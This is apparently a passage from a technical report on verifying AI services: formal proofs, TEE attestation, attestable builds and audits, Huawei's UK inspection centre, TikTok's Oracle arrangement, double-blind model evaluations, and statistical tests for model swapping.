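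The software that runs the model is probably a bigger obstacle to using such proofs in production than the model's size. llama2.c runs on an ordinary processor and is short enough for one person to read, whereas commercial services use much larger programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, with graphics processors that work on many customers' requests at once. The largest models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but Bastion's proof already covers every possible set of weights in its format.

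Those programs also do things that Bastion's rule forbids. Apple's nodes send out operational metrics, and WhatsApp's AI can send search queries to Meta's ordinary servers. To verify such a service, researchers would have to state exactly which information may leave and then prove that nothing else does. NEAR AI's server would have been particularly hard to verify because one of SGLang's administrative routes could load and run new code, and a proof about the original program would establish little about code loaded later.

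Updates add work because a proof about one compiled program doesn't automatically apply to the next version. For now, it may be more realistic to prove the properties of a small component that handles readable text, such as the 851 lines in AEGIS, and to review the rest by other means.

Imamura proposes having a TEE run automated checks on a program's source code and sign the results, which takes much less work than a proof. In a prototype, the TEE ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common security mistakes. A clean result shows only that the tool found none of the patterns it looks for. The prototype uses Intel SGX, so someone with an extracted key could forge the result.

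### Three claims that need separate evidence

An auditor who reports that a live service is safe is making three claims, and a valid attestation fully supports none of them.

| Claim | Evidence she needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | The chip maker's signature, a list of approved processors, and evidence of who controls the building | A forged report, as in TEE.fail |
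| The software is known | Matching measurements of the program, weights and settings, and a copy of the program to inspect | A different model behind a successful check, as in Kang's audit |
| The software behaves correctly | Code review, tests in an inspection environment and, where possible, proofs | A flaw in approved software, as at NEAR AI |

A customer needs a proof of correct behaviour, a matching hash and trustworthy hardware, all for the same machine. The proof is useful to her only if the server runs the proved program, and a matching hash shows that only if the hardware reported the hash correctly.

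A proof about one exact program remains valid as long as its assumptions hold, although the company may stop using that program. Evidence about hardware can suddenly be weakened by new research, even if an auditor collected it earlier. An auditor who relied on attestations from Milan processors in 2025 now has to consider whether somebody already knew how to extract the seed at the time. Her report should name the processor model and firmware version behind each attestation, so that readers can tell which conclusions a later attack affects.

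## Secret source code: Huawei's UK centre, TikTok and Oracle, and builds inside a sealed machine

The source code of llama2.c, the program in Kang's Bastion proof, is public, but most companies keep at least part of their code secret. They may show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. She then needs evidence that the program on the servers was built from the code she read, and customers need a reason to believe her.

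British inspectors tried to rebuild Huawei's software and compare the result with Huawei's version. TikTok planned to have its inspector, Oracle, compile and deliver the software. A more recent design compiles the software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a record of the inputs and outputs.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the final decision on which products they examined. An Oversight Board began work in early 2014 and published annual reports. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was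 deputy chair. Each year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The centre's new building, fully in use by November 2018, was cleared to hold all of Huawei's source code. It also contained copies of customers' networks, so staff could attack the equipment without disrupting phone calls. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Some were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors in code that the public could reach. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

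### Was it the same program?

These findings applied to Britain's networks only if the source code in Banbury had produced the software that operators installed. To check, the centre tried to build each product from source and compare the result with Huawei's official release. The board called the goal "binary equivalence", which allowed the two programs to differ as long as the inspectors could explain every difference. This is a looser standard than a reproducible build, but it takes more work to apply because comparing hashes can only show that two files differ, and the inspectors must then find out why.

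The first attempt, in 2011, failed because the inspectors did not have all the code. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts that related to features British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code and its build environments, and the code appears to have been complete from 2017.

The centre then managed a repeatable build of one product, which connects homes to broadband. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

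Work on further products led the inspectors to examine how Huawei built its software, and they found problems throughout the process:

- The virtual machines that Huawei used for building still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds.
- Many build tools were long out of support. Some gave different results from the same input, or changed how they optimised a program according to the machine's settings.
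- Components with the same version number differed significantly, and some newer products contained older versions of a component than their predecessors.

The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. By early 2019 the board doubted that it was worth continuing to compare programs until Huawei had redesigned its build process. It wrote that nobody could be confident before then that the code in Banbury was exactly the code used to build the software in British networks.

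### Eight builds, then a ban

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had verified eight product builds. For those products, the NCSC could be confident that inspectors had examined what operators were running. But Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted it would last. The four British operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately.

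The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again reported eight builds, this time for 2020. Huawei had promised equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, but the published reports stop too early to show whether it kept the promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had released no report since 2021, although the centre was still operating.

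In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. This made it harder for the centre to buy equipment, and in November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. In July 2020 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC also advised operators to stop buying certain products, because it feared it could not provide enough assurance about them under new American rules.

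In June 2024 the government said that the oversight committee's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. In March 2025 a minister told a parliamentary committee that Huawei's removal from 5G was still on course, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025). CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists a routine filing from the centre's company in December 2025. The filing shows that the company still existed, but not that inspectors were still reading code.

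The centre was good at finding flaws, but linking the code to the installed software was much harder. Doing so for eight builds took from 2011 to 2019. The centre had an advantage that an auditor of an AI service lacks, because British operators ran the equipment and could check the software they received before installing it. An AI company usually runs its own servers and could replace a program the day after inspectors approved it.

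### TikTok's inspector as builder

TikTok's plan avoided the comparison. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would give Oracle, an American software and cloud company, the source code instead of a finished app. Oracle would inspect the code, compile it and deliver the app to Apple's and Google's stores. It would also host American users' data. TikTok called the plan Project Texas and proposed it to the US government in a draft agreement in August 2022.

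If Oracle compiles exactly the code it has inspected, the build does not have to be reproducible, and disorder on the developer's build machines does not matter because nobody uses them. But Oracle still has to understand the code, and compiling it does not help with that.

TikTok carried out parts of the plan without waiting for the government's agreement. It set up an American subsidiary for data security and began routing US users' data to Oracle's cloud. Its chief executive, Shou Chew, told Congress in March 2023 that Oracle had already begun inspecting the source code.

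The government never accepted the draft agreement, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see the app banned. Defending the law in court, the government argued that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them, and that the code kept changing. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so automated tools would have had to do nearly all the reviewing. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

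### The recommendation algorithm under the joint venture

On 22 January 2026 TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture said it would review and validate source code continuously, with Oracle as its security partner. It also said it would retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep the algorithm in Oracle's cloud.

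The algorithm had been at the centre of the dispute because ByteDance developed and maintained it in China, and American officials feared that the Chinese government could use it to influence what people saw. Inspecting source code can only partly address that concern. The code describes how the system learns and ranks videos, but which videos a user sees also depends on weights learned from what people watch.

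Suppose the algorithm had learned to show fewer videos about a protest. An inspector might find nothing suspicious in the source code, because no line would mention protests. She would have to test the trained system, for example by giving it similar videos on different subjects and comparing how widely it would show them. Retraining could remove the bias if the venture starts with fresh weights and trustworthy data, but some of the bias could survive if it starts with ByteDance's weights. The training code also needs inspection, since it could reintroduce a bias.

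The joint venture makes Oracle less independent. In 2022 Oracle would have been a contractor checking another company's code, but it now owns part of the business whose code it helps to check, and it also hosts the system. The venture reduces the risk from ByteDance, which was the law's purpose, but users have to trust Oracle in all three roles. The announced arrangement did not include a measurement of the inspected code that a user's phone could compare with the live servers, so outsiders have to rely on Oracle's assurance that the servers run that code.

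### A sealed machine that compiles

Compiling the code inside a TEE could remove the need to trust the company that owns the machine. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, partly in response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders broke into the company's build server and added malicious code to its updates. Reading the source code would not have revealed the attack, because the intruders left it unchanged.

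The system works roughly as follows:

1. The host starts a fresh TEE from a public image, which contains the build tools and a small supervising program.
2. A sandbox, a confined area inside the TEE, downloads the source code and build instructions. The supervisor stores their hash and will not accept another one.
3. The build runs in the sandbox. Because build instructions can execute any code they like, the supervisor treats everything in the sandbox as hostile from this point.
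4. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished program. The hardware then signs that hash together with the source hash and the measurement of the TEE's image.
5. The host publishes the signed certificate in a transparency log and destroys the TEE.

The order of events matters because, without the supervisor, a malicious build script could compile harmful code and then replace the stored hash with that of a harmless version. The script can still report a false hash for the finished program, but anyone who receives the program will hash it and see that it doesn't match the certificate.

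Hugenroth and colleagues designed the system mainly for source code that is not confidential, but they note that TEEs can also keep code secret. A developer who wants secrecy should copy all outside components into the project beforehand, so that the build needs no internet connection through which code could leak.

*Kettle* (2026), which describes a later system of the same kind, explains the trade-off between attestable and reproducible builds. A reproducible build requires less trust, because anyone with the source can repeat it. An attestable build saves people that work but requires them to trust the TEE's hardware. It is also better suited to secret code, because customers without the source could not repeat the build.

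### What the sealed build costs

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves and has fewer than 5,000 lines of code. To test it on difficult cases, the researchers built five packages from the Debian operating system that nobody had yet made reproducible. They also built several other programs, including the Linux kernel and Clang, a large compiler. Clang needed no changes to its source code or build scripts. By contrast, Debian's developers took twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible system image.

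The TEE took about 42 seconds to start on average. The table excludes that delay and compares the builds with the same work in an ordinary sandbox on the host.

| Project | Ordinary sandbox | TEE, standard sandbox | TEE, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small projects and two large ones | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| Neovim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

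The standard sandbox made the whole set about 14% slower, but Neovim built faster in the TEE, probably because the TEE keeps all its files in memory. The hardened sandbox, which intercepts every request that the build makes to the operating system, slowed builds far more. A cautious auditor would probably still prefer it, because the certificate depends on hostile build scripts staying inside the sandbox.

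These costs are modest for a company that releases software every few days. Renting the machine for the smaller builds cost about $0.34 an hour, before charges for fast storage.

The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found attacks only when users skipped the checks on the certificate and the log. The researchers assumed that the TEE itself was sound.

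### Adding a certificate for the audit

A build certificate connects a program to its source code but doesn't show what the code does. Imamura therefore pairs it with a signed audit of the same source from a second TEE. A customer can then learn that a secret program passed a particular check without seeing the program or its source.

The two certificates contain:

- **Build:** (source hash, build-configuration hash, program measurement)
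- **Audit:** (source hash, build-configuration hash, auxiliary-input hash, audit settings, verdict)

The build configuration determines how the tools turn source into a program, and can switch features on or off. The auxiliary input is anything else the audit needs, such as a mathematical proof for the tool to check. The company can keep both secret and reveal only their hashes. The audit settings and the verdict are public, because without them a customer could not tell what the tool had looked for.

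A company can safely keep a proof secret because the tool will reject a faulty one, but a secret list of files to skip could hide a file that leaks data. Anything that changes what the verdict means therefore belongs in the public settings.

### Seven steps from secret code to a live server

Suppose a clinic wants to use a company's chatbot to answer patients' questions. The company won't show anyone its server program, but claims that the program never writes patients' messages to disk. The company has a mathematical proof of this, which it also wants to keep secret. One TEE builds the program and another checks the proof. Both run public software that the clinic's expert has inspected. The hashes here are shortened.

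1. **Certify.** The company gives its source and build configuration to the building TEE, and receives the program and the certificate (`a17c`, `5d02`, `e8b4`). It then gives the source, the configuration and its proof to the auditing TEE. The audit certificate is (`a17c`, `5d02`, `93f1`, "no message is written to disk", proof accepted).
2. **Deploy.** The company installs the program on its servers, which also have TEEs.
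3. **Deliver.** It sends both certificates to the clinic.
4. **Attest the live server.** The clinic sends the server a fresh random number and gets back a signed report with the measurement `e8b4`.
5. **Check the build certificate.** The clinic calculates the measurement of the public building software and confirms that this software ran in a genuine TEE. It also hashes the three values in the certificate and compares the result with the hash that the hardware signed.
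6. **Check the audit certificate.** The clinic does the same for the auditing software and the five values in its certificate.
7. **Link them.** Both certificates contain the source hash `a17c` and the configuration hash `5d02`, and the program measurement in the build certificate matches the live server's `e8b4`.

The clinic now has evidence that the live server started with a program built from the audited code. If the company tries to cheat, one of the comparisons should fail:

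| What the company does | What the clinic notices |
|---|---|
| Runs a different program | The live measurement is not `e8b4` |
| Has a cleaner version of the code audited | The source hashes differ |
| Switches on message logging in the build configuration | The configuration hashes differ |
| Alters the audit tool so that it accepts everything | The tool's measurement doesn't match the public release |
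| Changes the verdict afterwards | The five values no longer produce the signed hash |

The certificates record work that finished earlier, so they don't need a random number from the clinic. The company can issue them once and send the same ones to every customer, and only the live server has to produce something new.

The hashes hide the files' contents well if those contents are hard to guess. If the build configuration contained a single on-off setting, the clinic could hash both versions and see which one matched.

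### How much of this exists

Imamura's prototype covers only part of the first step. It checks a Python script's syntax, scans the code with Bandit, and signs the verdicts and the script's hash, but omits the rest of the full certificate. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole chain from a secret program to a live server, at least with this design. Imamura gives no timings, and the closest available measurements are of Hugenroth's builds, which do not include an audit.

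Imamura expects the TEE to slow an audit by a roughly constant factor, since existing tools can run in it almost unchanged. The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which would not depend on the TEE's hardware. It shows cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the computation's secret inputs. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) uses such proofs to show that a particular compiler turned a given source into a given program. Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for large builds, long tests or AI audits, because the work of producing a proof grows with the complexity of the computation.

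### Showing only the good results

A company can run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones. The certificates would all be genuine, but customers would have no way to know about the unfavourable audits.

This is particularly easy when a test involves chance. Fuzzing, for instance, feeds a program many random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. If one fuzzing run has a 60% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw, a company that runs the test five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.6⁵), and can send its customers the certificate from that run.

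Imamura recommends that customers specify the audit they require instead of accepting whichever the company offers. This prevents a company from choosing an easy test, but not from repeating a required test until it passes. The customer could also choose the seed, the number from which the tool generates its random inputs. The company would first have to commit to a hash of its source code, because otherwise it could adjust the code to pass with that seed.

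Publishing certificates in a permanent public record would help only if companies could not leave out the failures. The auditing TEE could, for example, start only after the source hash and settings of the planned run were in the record. If a company ran five audits and published one verdict, customers would see all five entries and could ask about the four missing verdicts. A company could still test its code privately beforehand with the same public tools. That is harmless if it fixes the flaws it finds, but it could also use the tests to learn how to hide them.

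### What the tools can miss

In the clinic's example, the audit tool accepted a proof that no message is written to disk. That verdict would be correct even if the program sent every message over the network to another company. The clinic should have required a proof that messages leave only in the encrypted reply to the patient.

Even with a well-chosen question, the verdict is only as good as the tool:

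| Tool | What a good verdict shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated property follows from the stated assumptions | Anything outside the property, or a false assumption |
| Fuzzing | No failure appeared during this run | Inputs that the run did not try |
| Pattern scanner, such as Bandit | The tool found none of its known patterns | A flaw written in an unfamiliar way |
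| AI code reviewer | The model reported no problem | A flaw that the model overlooked or that someone disguised |

An AI reviewer comes closest to what the inspectors in Banbury did, because it can look for problems nobody has described in advance. But in the AEGIS trial, one of two AI agents missed two of the ten planted violations, and a hostile developer could use the same model and instructions to practise evading review.

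The build tools can also be compromised. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, with nothing suspicious in any source code. If the public build image contained such a compiler, the certificate would be valid but the program would still have the backdoor. In Hugenroth's prototype, the image's measurement covers the compiler, so customers at least know which one the company used and can reject programs built with it if someone later discovers a problem.

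Some code may also fall outside both certificates. A program can load shared libraries when it starts, and an operator could replace one of them without changing the program. The live server's attestation has to cover those libraries, or it would leave the same kind of gap that WhatsApp's auditors found with unmeasured settings.

### Who should own the sealed machine

A company could in theory run the building and auditing TEEs in its own data centre. After TEE.fail, anyone relying on the certificates would be unwise to accept this, because the company could extract the machine's signing key and forge both certificates.

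Imamura therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud provider. This would suit a small software company better than a leading AI developer, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have AI businesses. A developer might hesitate to send its most valuable code to a competitor's building, where the competitor could attack the hardware. Customers could reduce the risk of forgery by requiring certificates from two hosts, but the developer would then have to trust both with its secrets.

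If researchers break the security of a type of processor, its maker can withdraw approval, which invalidates certificates from those processors. The company then has to repeat the build and the audit on safer hardware. Unless the build is reproducible, the new program will have a different measurement, and the company must also install it on every server. Reproducible builds are therefore useful even when nobody outside the company can read the source.

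They also allow a stronger arrangement, proposed by Hugenroth and colleagues, in which a developer builds the same code in TEEs from several chip makers. If all the results are identical, a customer is protected as long as at least one maker's TEE is sound, and doesn't have to know which.

### Pairing certificates with human inspectors

The build certificate can also be used with a human audit. An inspector could read the secret source code in a secure room and publish the hash of the code she read. The certificate would link that hash to a program measurement, and users' devices could check the live servers for that measurement.

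| Arrangement | Who examines the code | Who builds the program | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's centre | Vetted staff of a Huawei-owned company | Huawei, with the centre repeating some builds | The board's annual reports, until 2021 |
| TikTok's 2022 plan | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle's assurances |
| Attestable build and audit | Automated tools in a TEE | Public software in a TEE | Both certificates and the live server's attestation |
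| Inspector with an attestable build | A person the customer trusts | Public software in a TEE | The inspector's signed hash, the build certificate and the live server's attestation |

This would have addressed the British inspectors' main difficulty. Huawei could have kept its non-reproducible tools if it ran its builds inside the TEE, and the inspectors would not have had to explain each difference between two programs. The hash of the incomplete code that Huawei sent before 2017 would also not have matched the one in the build certificate, so the inspectors could have noticed the problem at the first delivery.

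A build certificate would let the joint venture's customers check that the program running on TikTok's servers was built from code Oracle had approved, without relying on Oracle to compile it honestly. They would still depend on Oracle's judgment of the code. The certificate also would not cover the recommendation algorithm's weights, so the servers would have to measure those separately each time the venture retrained the algorithm.

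## Testing a secret model with secret questions: sealed evaluations

In the clinic example, only the company had something to keep secret. An auditor who tests an AI model often needs to keep her questions secret too. If the developer sees them, they may end up in the training data for its next model, which could then score well whether or not it is safe. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can also be dangerous if the wrong people see them.

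*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to keep private. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, partly because sending the fully secret questions through OpenAI's own interface would have exposed them. The worry is realistic. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

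A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the model's weights secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the questions, and the TEE releases only the result.

### From a secret test to an answer that users can check

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a test of this kind that also ties the result to the model people later use. Imamura's certificates do something similar for source code. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's code and questions. Their agreement matters because the public will see only hashes of the code and questions, and so can't judge whether the questions are good.

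The design then has three steps:

1. Prepare the model. This step is optional. If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the test, another TEE compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. It signs a statement that the compressed model came from the original and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
2. Run the audit. A fresh TEE starts from a public image and creates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation, then use the key to send in the model and the test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall result. It signs that result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement.
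3. Serve the audited model. The TEE that will answer users fetches the earlier statements from the log. When the developer loads a model, the TEE compares its hash with the audited one and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the whole process:

| Goal | What it requires |
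|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the exact weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | The auditor can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the questions |
| Transparency | The public can see the base image, the build steps, and the hashes of the model and test |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next |
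| Output verifiability | Users can check that an answer came from the audited model |

The first step weakens the first goal. If the developer tests a compressed model and serves the original, the log proves that the two are related, but the score is still for the compressed model. Schnabl and colleagues treat that score as a valid approximation of the original's, though their own results show that the approximation can be rough.

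### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves and was used to test Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave had no graphics processor and limited memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising, and toxic conversation (ToxicChat). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

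| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figures put the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. The first is $5.80 divided by $2.61, but the second matches the cost of the ordinary processor divided by that of the graphics processor. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

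Encryption accounts for little of this, since the enclave was about 10% slower than the ordinary processor with the same number of cores. The enclave cost twice as much mainly because it needs a larger rented machine, part of which has to be left for the host. The rest of the difference comes from the lack of a graphics processor. At these speeds, 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the graphics processor.

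The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases and the uncompressed one in 2.6%, but their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the MMLU gap to compression and to a difference in how much text each model could process at once. An auditor looking for dangerous knowledge could therefore underestimate what a model knows by testing a compressed copy.

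Graphics processors with confidential-computing features avoid most of these drawbacks. NVIDIA puts the slowdown on its H100 below 5%, and OpenPcc measured a similar slowdown on a model of the same size. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 GB uncompressed, so an auditor could test the uncompressed model.

The largest models are still too large for a single chip. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 H100s, even at one byte per parameter. Using several chips also creates new ways to leak information, because the timing of messages between them may reveal how the developer has arranged the model.

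### Five rows of biology questions

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, free software for running computations on data that different organisations keep secret from one another. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains the basic idea. The auditor downloads a fake version of the model or data, writes her test against it, and submits the code. If the owners approve, the software runs her code on the real model or data and returns only the answer.

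In 2024, OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from OpenAI, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. They ran the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 GPU.

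The organisers mainly wanted to know whether two institutions could agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machine took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to receive the files, run the test and return the result.

The trial did not protect any real secrets. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, so the trial would have exposed a secret if Anthropic had brought its own model. Participants also found the security information too detailed and wanted something like the padlock a web browser shows for an encrypted connection.

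### Gemini in Google's own cloud

The first test with real secrets followed two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions.

AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the first evaluation. It used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which were requests for help with subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

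Both tests used PySyft in Google's Confidential Space, with an Intel processor and one H100. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor Gemini's responses. The machine released the encrypted responses to AVERI, whose staff decrypted and judged them. This gave the staff a chance to notice problems that a score alone would not show.

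Trask and colleagues' technical report, published in November, gives neither scores nor the number of prompts the evaluators used. The trial therefore gives the public evidence about the method but none about how safe Flash Lite is. Everyone who wrote the report comes from an organisation that took part.

Secret code caused the biggest difficulty. Both parties would normally read everything that runs in the TEE, but the program that runs a model can reveal how the developer built it. PySyft lets a developer redact the revealing lines as long as they call only functions on an agreed list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

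To use this method, Google would have had to run Gemini with components from open-source libraries only. The team decided this was too much work for the project, so some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. Google's model server communicated with the other software through local connections, which should make it harder to send prompts elsewhere, but AVERI could not confirm from the code that the server kept no copies of the prompts. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

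The evaluators also couldn't reproduce the official build of the operating system. The source code is open, but each official build uses Google's private signing keys, so an outsider's build comes out different. Finally, a Google service both signed and verified the attestation.

These compromises matter more here than they would for most Confidential Space customers, because Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom the evaluators wanted to hide their questions. The TEE.fail attack makes Google's physical control of the building a weakness too, although it would be strange for Google to take such a risk to steal a few hundred prompts.

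Running the test in a third company's cloud would be an improvement. PySyft permits this because either side can start the TEE, and the side that does so gains no special power except the ability to switch it off. But the developer might hesitate to put its weights on a competitor's servers.

### Is it the model that people use?

The results of even a perfect sealed test apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a reason to test one version and deploy another, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let an evaluator recognise it without learning how it works.

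A product name can't serve as that identifier. TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models* reports that from 1 December 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google announced the change, but a customer whose software still used the old name would be using a different model from the one tested.

A hash of the weights is a better identifier. Suppose AVERI had published a signed result for a model with the hash `6b1e` (shortened). A customer could rely on that result as long as the live server reported `6b1e`. If the developer trained the model further, the server would report a different hash and the old result would no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, and a customer's software could enforce that rule by comparing hashes.

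In the Gemini report, Trask and colleagues explain how the evaluators checked the software in the TEE, but not how anyone could compare the tested weights with those behind Google's public service. To allow that comparison, Google would have to run the service in TEEs that measure the weights, as in the third step of *Attestable Audits*.

The measurement would also need to cover the standing instructions, filters and generation settings, which Kang's audit found could go unchecked. For some tests, the evaluator wants a different model from the product. Bucknall and colleagues explain that measuring the worst a model could do requires a version without safeguards, which the developer would never offer to the public. A full audit might therefore publish two results, one for the unprotected model and one for the product.

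### Guessing the model from its answers

If an AI system doesn't provide attestations, an auditor can still study the text it returns. Different models tend to use different words, so a statistical test may reveal a model swap even if the operator doesn't cooperate.

These tests are good at telling unrelated models apart. A classifier from earlier research did so with about 98% accuracy. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with compressed copies of themselves, and its classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name didn't help either, because a compressed copy gives the same name.

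Cai and colleagues also tried a test that compares the distribution of a service's answers with the genuine model's. With smaller models, the test usually missed a compressed copy even when the copy gave every answer. It did better with larger models, but failed when the copy gave only a fifth of the answers. A dishonest operator could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

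Honest operators complicate the problem, because they run the same model with different settings. A service that makes its answers more random, or discourages repetition, can look as if it has switched models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by asking how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

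z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t is under the model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that measure over the tokens the model could have produced at that point. The sums run over all L tokens. A typical answer has a score near zero.

The auditor finds the level of randomness (the "temperature") at which the batch's scores balance out around zero. This corrects for most legitimate differences, because they affect all the answers. She then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one genuine answer in 740 would score that high, so several in a batch of 200 would be suspicious. To set the actual threshold, she runs the claimed model under many legitimate settings and measures how often it produces high scores by chance.

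The method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services. The researchers then replaced 10% of the answers with another model's and simulated audits of 200 requests. The test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. These are the results for services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, using each service's normal settings:

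| Model behind 10% of the answers | Audits that detected the swap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% |

The last two rows compare the same older model on two services and show that even the choice of host had a large effect. When that model supplied a quarter of the answers from the developer's platform, the test detected the substitution only 7% of the time. In a more tightly controlled setting, two older methods, including the rank-based test, never detected a 10% swap, though TokenRhythm had adapted both for the comparison.

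The false alarms matter when an auditor checks many services. Suppose she tests 100, of which five secretly replace a tenth of their answers. If the test catches all five but has a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, she will also accuse six or seven honest operators. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but it would be unfair to treat one result as proof. She can easily repeat the test, since each audit costs less than $0.16 in fees.

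| | Attested answers | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must do | Run the service in TEEs that measure the weights | Nothing |
| What the auditor needs | The tested model's hash | For the best methods, the claimed model's weights |
| A closely related model | Has a different hash | May go unnoticed |
| Answers covered | Every answer whose attestation the user checks | A sample |
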